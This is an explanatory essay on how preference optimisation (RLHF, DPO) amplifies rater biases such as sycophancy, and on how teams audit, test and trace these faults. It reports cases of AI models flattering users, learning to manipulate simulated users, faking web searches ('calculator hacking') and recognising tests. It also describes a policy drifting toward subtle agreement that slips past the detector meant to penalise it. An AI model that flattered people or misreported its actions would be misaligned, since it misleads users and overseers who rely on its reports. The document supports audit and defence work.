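A recent answer comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget in nats, they find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

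$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Suppose the true rewards of a large pool of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the pool is relevant to a given prompt. A policy that moves $K$ nats from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, roughly the gain from picking the best of $e^K$ random responses. The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt, and no policy can do better on average than the best of those. This caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The lower of the two limits applies.

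The budget $K$ should therefore grow with $\log M$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one allows movement that the data can't guide. Based on the upper limit, ten times as many comparisons support $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ more nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that such gains are attainable with a procedure that compares every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. For that procedure, ten times as many comparisons support only half as much, about 1.15 more nats.

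To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The comparisons came from up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with 300 pairs of responses each. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, optimised against each proxy by best-of-N or by reweighting the sample with the closed form, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. A line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variance in these peaks when the labels were exact, and 95–96% when noise reversed about a third of them. Lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted far worse, explaining 72–80% and 48–57% with exact labels.

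The exact form is less certain than these percentages suggest. Over the tested range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases only from 2.5 to 3.6, so other slowly growing curves fit nearly as well. For the smallest proxy, the fits of $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ were statistically indistinguishable, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies with exact labels. The evidence is solid that returns to more data diminish very quickly.

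The advice on $K$ rests on the stylised model. The experiments fitted the height of the peak against $M$, but not the KL at which the peak occurred. They involved no policy training or human raters, and the gold rewards were visibly skewed, whereas the theory assumes a normal distribution. In the theory, the ideal proxy's gain levels off rather than falls when $K$ is too large, so the theory doesn't explain why true reward declines.

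A more serious limit for a team worried about bias is that the model contains no systematic error, since every label comes from the true reward, with or without random noise. Ten times as much data would not remove a 60:40 lean towards agreement, and 2.3 extra nats of KL are more than enough to raise agreement from 20% to 100%. More data justifies a larger KL budget only for the part of the error that more data can remove.

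### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) amplifies a bias in the same way, although it has no separate reward model. Solving the closed form for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right).$$

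DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time on every mixed pair and the fit is exact, the term in brackets equals 0.405. The odds of agreement then grow by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$, just as in the table. At β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, agreement again rises to 94%.

The result can be worse with finite data. Most pairs have a single label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. A model that memorises individual pairs is therefore not restrained by the 40% of choices that should limit this increase, and β no longer determines where the increase stops.

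The DPO loss also depends only on the ratios for the responses in the dataset. Suppose training lowers the winner's probability from 1% to 0.5% and the loser's from 1% to 0.05%. The loss has improved because the winner is now ten times as likely as the loser, but 1.45 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that no rater compared. Unlike PPO, DPO neither scores such responses with a reward model nor counts them in a KL penalty.

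Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality also rises and then falls with direct alignment methods. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, argues that these methods still make the trade-off easier to manage because they can work with fixed KL distances. Setting β doesn't guarantee a particular distance, so a team should sample from the trained policy and measure its actual KL from the reference policy.

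A team without a reward model can still run an audit. It can treat $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as an implicit reward and compute the average gap in that reward between agreeing and correcting responses, as it would with an ordinary reward model.

### When a KL penalty does not protect

The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on the gain from a KL divergence of $K$ nats assumes normally distributed rewards. The same limit applies to the reward model's errors if they are normally distributed under the reference policy. If their standard deviation is 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference can raise its average error by at most 0.55. A small KL divergence therefore limits the damage from such errors.

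The KL penalty offers no such protection if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that errors above $t$ have a probability of $t^{-3}$, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives those responses 1% of its probability raises its average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. More extreme errors allow a larger increase with less divergence. Errors above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$, and giving those responses 0.01% raises the average error by about 150, with a divergence of 0.003 nats. In the limit, the proxy reward grows without bound and the KL divergence shrinks to zero, while the true reward stays the same. Changing β makes no difference, because $Z$ is infinite and no optimal policy exists.

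Real systems are less extreme. Many reward models normalise their activations before the last layer, which caps the score. Training by sampling will also never find a response with a probability of $10^{-18}$ unless a path of more likely responses leads to it. But even a finite tail can cause trouble if it is long enough that a few odd responses score far higher than good ones. A team can check for this by plotting the rewards of several thousand responses per prompt and reading the highest-scoring ones. It can also clip rewards at a level that good responses already reach, which limits how much the rest of the tail can contribute.

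### Controlling the optimisation

#### KL budgets and the strength of the penalty

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main lever in practice. Raising its coefficient, β, reduces all amplification, including the amplification the team wants. Doubling β has the same effect on agreement as halving the reward gap, but it also halves the pull towards correct and helpful answers. A larger β makes most sense when the team suspects errors it can't identify, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* recommends one for this reason.

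A KL budget protects well only against behaviour that is rare in the reference policy. Making a behaviour of probability $p$ certain requires a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats. That is 13.8 nats for a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, 6.9 for one in a thousand, but only 1.6 for one in five. A budget of 5 nats would therefore prevent a one-in-a-thousand behaviour from appearing in every response, but sycophancy that starts at 20% could still rise to 100%.

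Averaging over prompts loosens the KL budget further. If users state a false belief in 5% of prompts, raising the model's rate of agreement on those prompts from 20% to 94% adds only 0.064 nats to the overall average. The team should therefore report KL separately for each kind of prompt it audited, and read the responses in any category where KL is rising much faster than in the others.

#### Early stopping

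The proxy reward can't reveal the turning point, so finding it requires another measurement. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. The team optimised the policy against one model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

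This method takes little compute and catches errors specific to the half of the data a model was trained on. It can't catch the raters' biases, because both models learn them.

Using early stopping to limit bias requires judgements from outside the training data. At regular checkpoints, independent or expert raters can compare the policy's answers with the reference policy's on a fixed set of prompts, with facts checked, while the team tracks how often the policy agrees with false claims. The team should set a limit for that rate before training starts. With only a few hundred comparisons per checkpoint, the best of ten checkpoints will have scored highest partly by chance, so the team should confirm its choice on a fresh set of prompts.

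#### Other measures of distance

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1)^2$ under the reference policy. Because the ratio is squared, the penalty becomes very large when the policy moves probability onto responses that were almost impossible under the reference policy. The two heavy-tailed policies above have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.003 nats, but their $\chi^2$ divergences are about 100,000 and 10 billion.

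The measure also leads to a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and express gains in standard deviations. Splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the remainder, gives

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

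With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, true reward must have improved by at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain took a divergence of 4, the lower bound would be negative and would no longer guarantee any improvement. Using the bound requires estimating $\rho$ from real judgements, and the correlation can be high overall but low on prompts with false beliefs.

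Switching from KL to $\chi^2$ helps much less against behaviour that is already common. At β = 0.1 in the table, raising agreement from 0.1% to 5.5% produces about an eighth as much KL divergence as raising it from 20% to 94%, while the $\chi^2$ divergences are nearly the same, at 2.9 and 3.4. The $\chi^2$ penalty is therefore relatively stricter on rare behaviour, and sycophancy is often not rare.

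#### Selecting answers at deployment

A team can leave some preferences out of training and apply them when the model answers, by sampling several candidates and choosing among them with a scorer. *Optimal Use of Preferences* favours this when objectives may change, because a policy concentrated on one objective loses responses that another would need. This is best-of-N sampling, so it still amplifies any bias in the scorer. A team can replace the scorer in an afternoon, while retraining the policy takes longer. However, each answer requires several times the computation, which rules the method out for many products.

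#### A penalty on agreement alone

The remaining control acts on the unwanted behaviour and leaves the rest of the reward intact. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest in KL to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all those that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy. There is exactly one, and training reaches it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of each agreeing response:

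$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

When rewards are equal within each group, $\lambda^*$ is the positive reward gap. In the example, the penalty is 0.405, and agreement returns to 20% at every β. The penalty doesn't change relative preferences within each group, so the policy still favours the clearer of two corrections. The penalty is zero if the reward already favours correction enough that agreement would fall.

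In realistic cases the penalty depends on β through the tails of the reward distribution, so the team has to recompute it whenever β changes. Computing a separate value for every prompt would be impractical, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This value keeps average agreement at the reference policy's level, though agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

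The penalty removes only the amplification. A team that finds 20% unacceptable has to subtract more than $\lambda^*$, and the optimality result does not apply to a larger penalty.

Its practical weakness is that it requires detecting, during training, both that a response agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. The paper suggests detecting agreement with an AI judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe, which reads the feature from a model's internal activations. All three make mistakes, particularly when a response endorses a belief through selective framing rather than explicitly.

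Optimisation amplifies those mistakes. Suppose the detector catches 80% of agreeing answers and misses the other 20% because they agree more subtly. At β = 0.1, the detected answers gain nothing, but the odds of the missed ones still grow 58-fold relative to corrections. Agreement ends up at 76% instead of 20%, and more than nine-tenths of it is in the subtle form the detector misses, so a dashboard using the same detector would show success. At β = 0.2, agreement would be 37%. Practitioners therefore need to test a detector on responses from the policy in training, at several checkpoints, and have people read a sample of the answers it passed. The bias may also have moved to a neighbouring feature.

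Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That result supports the general approach, but nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

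## Deciding on release and tracing faults found afterwards

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update, why it went ahead with the launch and what it thinks went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

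When OpenAI updates a model in ChatGPT, it often tests many small changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In earlier research, models trained on this kind of signal had learned to manipulate simulated users.

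The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI then A/B tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

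Some of the expert testers who try out each OpenAI model by hand said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. The company weighed favourable numbers against the unease of a few testers and launched the model because users had liked it. It has since called that the wrong decision.

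The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first and paying users followed on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

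These events are well established, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams traced the sycophancy to the heavy weight given to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts gives the reward weights or the result of training without the new thumbs reward. That reward is a likely cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy it caused.

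The accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

### Why the A/B test could not expose the error

An A/B test gives one group of users the new model and another group the old one, then compares the two groups on chosen measures. OpenAI's measures included thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were part of both the training reward and the test of the trained model.

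To see the problem in its purest form, suppose that the reward $r$ is exactly the approval a response will get from users, and that the old model is the reference policy. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. Since keeping the old model would incur no penalty, the optimal policy must do at least as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

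If training on user approval has changed the model at all, the new model will win an A/B test scored by approval on the same kinds of prompts, whether users approve of accuracy or flattery. The win shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether approval was the right thing to optimise. In OpenAI's case, thumbs ratings were only one of several rewards, so a win was not guaranteed, but any bias in them pushed the training and the test in the same direction.

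Approval can rise even when a new model corrects fewer false beliefs. As a hypothetical example, suppose that among users who state a false belief, 70% approve of an answer that agrees with them and 60% approve of a correction. The old model agrees with 20% of these users and the new one with 60%. Approval rises from 62% to 66%, while the share of users who get a correction falls from 80% to 40%. With 5,000 ratings in each group, the rise in approval is more than four times its standard error. A larger test would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new model is better.

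OpenAI's first response was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and some users may never tire of being flattered. A better remedy is to also measure an outcome that doesn't depend on what users like. The team can sample conversations from both groups in which the user makes a checkable false claim. Graders who don't know which model wrote each reply can then mark whether it endorsed the claim. With about 680 such conversations per group, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in endorsement from 10% to 15%.

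### Checks before release

#### Tests that can block a launch

Before April 2025, OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. Afterwards it promised to consider blocking launches over these behaviours, or over problems with reliability or personality, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

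The team should set the limit for a blocking test before it sees the results. The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, because a bad model can pass a small test by luck. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model endorses the user's false claim on 9 of 300 prompts. The observed rate is 3%, but the 95% interval extends to about 5.6%, so the model has not yet passed and the team should run more prompts.

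Changes in tone may emerge only in long conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's safety tests, describes how the company now tests models on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. Simulated users hold extended conversations with a model, and OpenAI checks every reply rather than just the last one. OpenAI also tests GPT-5.5 Instant for disallowed content without the product's other safeguards, to see what the model itself does.

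A paired test is more sensitive than a comparison of two models' average scores. Both models answer the same prompts, and the test uses only the prompts on which exactly one model fails. If the models are equally good, either is equally likely to be the one that fails. With 20 such prompts, a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. OpenAI used this test, known as McNemar's test, to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor on difficult prompts. The share of acceptable responses fell significantly on gore, from 0.867 to 0.703, and on sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806. The drop on hateful content, from 0.904 to 0.827, was larger than the drop on sexual content but was not statistically significant. A non-significant result may therefore mean only that there were too few prompts on which exactly one model failed, and a team should not treat it as a pass.

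A failed test also needs checking before anyone retrains the model. GPT-5.5 scored poorly on hateful content, but OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, and its policies allow such translations.

#### Changes tested together

Changes that look harmless one at a time can be harmful together, because their effects on the reward gap add up and the odds of the unwanted behaviour grow exponentially with the total. Suppose that existing rewards score flattering answers 0.2 lower than others, that the reference policy flatters 20% of the time, and that β is 0.1. Optimisation then reduces flattery to 3.3%. Three proposed changes each raise the gap by 0.08. Any one of them raises flattery to 7.0%, an increase that a team might accept or overlook. All three together bring the gap to +0.04 and flattery to 27%, which is more than before optimisation and about twice the 14%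 that adding up the three separate increases would suggest.

A primary reward can also lose its influence without anyone changing it. In this example, it still penalises flattery as strongly as before, but the additions outweigh it.

The team can catch part of this before training by computing the gap in weighted total reward on mixed pairs. It can then train once with all the changes and once with each change left out. With five changes, this takes 6 runs, whereas testing every combination would take 32. Smaller models or shorter runs use less compute but may miss effects that appear only at full scale.

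#### An earlier checkpoint as the baseline

Comparing a new model only with its predecessor can hide a slow drift. After the April release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the April update. The company kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

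If each of five updates raises the rate of agreement with false claims by two percentage points, each may pass a comparison with the previous release, yet the model ends up ten points worse. A release report should therefore compare the new model with both the previous release and the checkpoint from before preference optimisation. That checkpoint is a fixed baseline and needn't be a good model overall. A large difference from it shows that preference training is changing the behaviour, even if the latest update added little.

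#### When testers and metrics disagree

OpenAI has promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, but in its account it does not specify how much evidence is enough or who decides. A workable rule would let testers delay a launch for a fixed time but not block it indefinitely.

Testers would first describe their objection as a behaviour that others can recognise, with examples. "It feels off" might become "it praises the question before answering". The launch then waits, perhaps for a week, while people who have not seen the objection compare 100 pairs of answers from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the models behave alike, there is less than a 2% chance that the new one will show more of the behaviour in 61 or more pairs. A clear difference that conflicts with the written specification blocks the launch. Otherwise, a named person may approve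 the launch and must record the reasons.

Waiting delays some good updates. If a bad launch does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay and the comparison would catch the fault, waiting is worthwhile whenever the testers have more than a 5% chance of being right. A ratio of 20 seems low for a product that had 500 million weekly users.

### Replaying real conversations

Tests written in advance cover only the faults their writers anticipated, and models can often recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI now also uses another approach, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample real conversations with a current model, with identifying information removed. The candidate model writes a new reply to a user's message, and an AI grader checks the replies for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they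 measure the same behaviours in real use to see how accurately the simulation predicted them.

Asked whether transcripts came from tests, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only about 5% of real or replayed conversations. Among categories of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult prompts.

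For GPT-5.4 as a whole, however, the forecasts were no better on the planned statistical measure than assuming that rates would stay the same. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

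OpenAI first saw calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes a passage from OpenAI saying that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If the quotation is accurate, calculator hacking was another effect of a faulty reward. OpenAI now checks for the behaviour routinely, and the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card includes its rate among those estimated from replayed conversations. In the card, OpenAI describes these estimates mainly as a way to spot serious regressions. It would investigate a more substantial deterioration but doesn't specify how large that would have to be.

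Replaying can miss sycophancy in which a new model draws users further into a false belief turn by turn, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the conversations with simulated users seem better suited to detecting this fault. Replaying can also miss rare failures. If one conversation in 10 million leads to a catastrophe, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing a case. OpenAI wrote in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

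OpenAI has also acted on its conclusion that no launch is small. It had not announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. But in August 2026, it published safety evaluations for an incremental update to GPT-5.6. It ran them at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way.

### Finding faults after release

Some faults will reach users despite these checks. To find them, OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then consider whether the model did something wrong. The company uses mood to guide the search, not as a training target, which avoids repeating the mistake with thumbs ratings. But the method tends to miss flattery, because flattered users are usually pleased. A search for sycophancy should also include conversations where the user's mood suddenly improved, and some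 chosen at random.

According to Pearl (2026) in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, OpenAI also adopted a policy in September 2026 of reporting misaligned behaviour before fully explaining or fixing it, and published six cases. Early reports let outsiders look for the same fault in other models, but any cause proposed in them is provisional.

#### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a more detailed investigation. It explains why the company's models had a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, but mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

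The first clue was that the words were concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose system prompt asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. A playful prompt could explain some of this without any fault in training, so OpenAI compared the scores that each reward gave to responses with and without the creature words on the same training tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favouring the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

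The goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where this reward had never applied. During training, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, which suggests that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to those without it. It could also pass to later models, because OpenAI reused model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

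OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. The evidence for the cause is better than in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI measured how an individual reward scored matched responses. But the percentage of datasets shows only the direction of the preference, not its size, and OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests a spread to other settings.

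### Tracing a fault to its stage

A team should first rerun the prompts that produced the fault without the product's system prompt, memory and other additions. If the fault disappears, one of these additions triggers it, and restoring them one at a time will show which. If it remains, the model learned it in training. Changing the system prompt may still reduce the harm while the team investigates.

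The team compares the log-odds of the behaviour at checkpoints from successive training stages, starting with the pretrained model. A jump during supervised fine-tuning points to the examples the model imitated. If an earlier model wrote those examples, as in the goblin case, that model's reward can have influenced them. A jump during preference optimisation points to the reward or to how the model generalised from it. A rate that was high from the start and never changed points to pretraining.

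*Score matched responses with each reward.* The team takes responses to the same prompt with and without the behaviour and computes the reward gap separately for each reward. If $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is its gap, the total gap is

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k.$$

Suppose a correctness reward has weight 1 and a gap of −0.25, a thumbs reward has weight 0.5 and a gap of 0.6, and a style reward has weight 0.2 and a gap of 0.1. The contributions are −0.25, +0.30 and +0.02, for a total of +0.07. At β = 0.1, this total doubles the odds of the behaviour if rewards are equal within each group. Without the thumbs reward, the total would be −0.23 and the odds would fall to a tenth of their original value.

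The prompts must come from the settings in which each reward applied during training. Scoring only ordinary conversations would have missed the cause of the goblins, because the Nerdy reward was not applied to them. If no reward scores the behaviour higher in any setting, the team should look at the highest-scoring responses, since a few outliers can outweigh the average under strong optimisation. If the behaviour is absent there too, the model may have learned it as a side effect of something else the reward encouraged.

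When a learned reward favours the behaviour, the team audits the mixed pairs behind it. If raters also favoured the behaviour, the fault began with their judgements or the instructions they were given. If they didn't, the reward model acquired the preference in training. Thumbs ratings don't compare two answers to the same prompt, so for these the team should compare approval rates among similar requests. It should also search the fine-tuning data for the behaviour, which is much easier if it has recorded which model wrote each example and which rewards were used to train that model.

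Scores and data can identify a reward as the likely cause of a fault, but only retraining without that reward shows whether the fault disappears. The new run should start from the same checkpoint and keep the same prompts, β and weights on the remaining rewards. If the software rescales the total reward to a fixed spread, removing one reward may strengthen the others, so the team should keep the old scale. Results vary between runs, so the team needs at least two or three runs with the reward and as many without it to tell a real difference from chance. As a second test, the team can add the suspected reward to the previous recipe, which did not produce the fault.

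| Suspect removed from the faulty recipe | Suspect added to the sound recipe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault disappears | Fault appears | The reward is enough to cause the fault |
| Fault disappears | No fault | The reward causes it only together with another change |
| Fault remains | Fault appears | The reward can cause it, but so can something else in the update |
| Fault remains | No fault | The cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the starting checkpoint |

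If the fault shrinks without disappearing, the reward explains part of it, and the team can repeat the test with the next suspected cause. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports this kind of retraining. In the goblin case, the company removed the reward and filtered the data together. That was a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but combining the measures won't show how much each contributed.

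## Judging how exposed a deployed system is

OpenAI could trace where the goblins came from because it had the rewards, the training data and the checkpoints. Most organisations that rely on a language model have none of these, but they can still judge how likely training is to have amplified a bias.

A system is exposed if its training could have amplified a bias, so a chatbot trained on its users' ratings is exposed even if nobody has tested it. Only tests of the deployed model's behaviour can show whether it has the bias. A chatbot that flatters everyone may do so because of its system prompt rather than its training, so showing that RLHF caused the bias also requires comparing checkpoints or doing a retraining run.

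### Six questions

1. *What supplies the reward?* Users' ratings of answers to their own questions carry the greatest risk of flattery. Hired raters can follow instructions, an AI judge adds biases of its own, and an automatic test rewards anything that passes.
2. *How strongly did training optimise the reward?* The KL coefficient matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, so a useful answer gives both, or the measured KL divergence.
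3. *How uncertain was the model beforehand?* A behaviour already present in a fifth of responses needs much less optimisation to take over than one that almost never occurs.
4. *Can users detect the error?* If they can't, they won't correct it, and their ratings may reward it.
5. *What does a mistake cost?* The cost includes harm to people who never used the system.
6. *Who can change the training?* A company that rents a model can only work around its faults.

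How often users notice errors can matter more than the error rate. Suppose one assistant endorses a false claim in 10% of relevant conversations, and users notice 95% of these errors. A second assistant does so in 2% of relevant conversations, but users notice 10% of the errors. Errors then go unnoticed in 0.5% of relevant conversations with the first assistant and 1.8% with the second.

Developers rarely publish how strongly they optimised a reward or how the model behaved beforehand, so judgements about commercial systems rest mostly on the other four questions.

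### General assistants

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants handle many kinds of requests, and their training may combine several rewards. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included user ratings among its rewards.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026) has the broadest evidence on how such models treat their users. It covers 11 models, tested on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed the act in 47% of the statements about potentially harmful acts.

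The 49% is easy to misread because it seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows each model's difference from that rate. The average difference was 48. If that is in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of actions, whereas a 48% relative increase would give only 58%. The Decoder notes that even the least sycophantic model endorsed users' actions far more often than humans did.

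These rates leave out many responses. The AI judge sorted responses into explicit approval, explicit disapproval, implicit approval and neutral, but the main measure for advice and harmful acts counts only the first two categories. For a typical model, those categories held 885 of the 3,027 responses to requests for advice. A preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that nearly every model stays above the human rate when all responses are counted. The exceptions are a Qwen model and the smaller Mistral model, which do not exceed the human rate if only explicit approval counts as endorsement.

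The Reddit result has a different weakness, because its 51% rate could reflect poor moral judgement as well as a bias toward the writer. The researchers selected posts whose writers people had judged "in the wrong" and asked the models for a one-word verdict, so a model that answered at random would side with the writer half the time. Testing posts whose writers were in the right would help separate the two explanations.

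#### Measurements since then

The preprint dates the tests to March–August 2025 and lists the models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. All have since had successors. Newer studies also lag behind current models. BNT's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian translation of a German article from November 2026, reports that researchers in Würzburg asked chatbots 192 questions in which a person defends manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour. The chatbots challenged the behaviour in nine out of ten cases, but some agreed with the user in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner white lies. This fits the idea that bias grows most where a model is uncertain, but agreement is also easiest to defend in grey areas. The models were at least a year old, and the test predates GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

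The article's one result for the newest models comes from Google's own tests, in which the latest Gemini falls short of the score the company considers well balanced. This is direct evidence of a remaining problem, but a developer's own measure can't show whether Gemini is better or worse than its competitors.

Systems that answer factual questions are also exposed. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* describes a University College London study for UNESCO in which models answered simple climate science questions correctly about 90% of the time. When users repeatedly disputed correct answers, accuracy fell by 31–35 percentage points, and all 15 models in this experiment eventually endorsed a false claim. Few real users argue for that long, so the experiment shows how far a model can be pushed rather than how often it happens. But in eight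 out of ten cases where a model changed to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection.

A model may do well on one such test and badly on another. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* reports on a study from the EMNLP conference in October 2026 that found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the other two. Removing a model's compliments therefore does not necessarily make it more likely to correct a false belief.

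### Companion and advice chatbots

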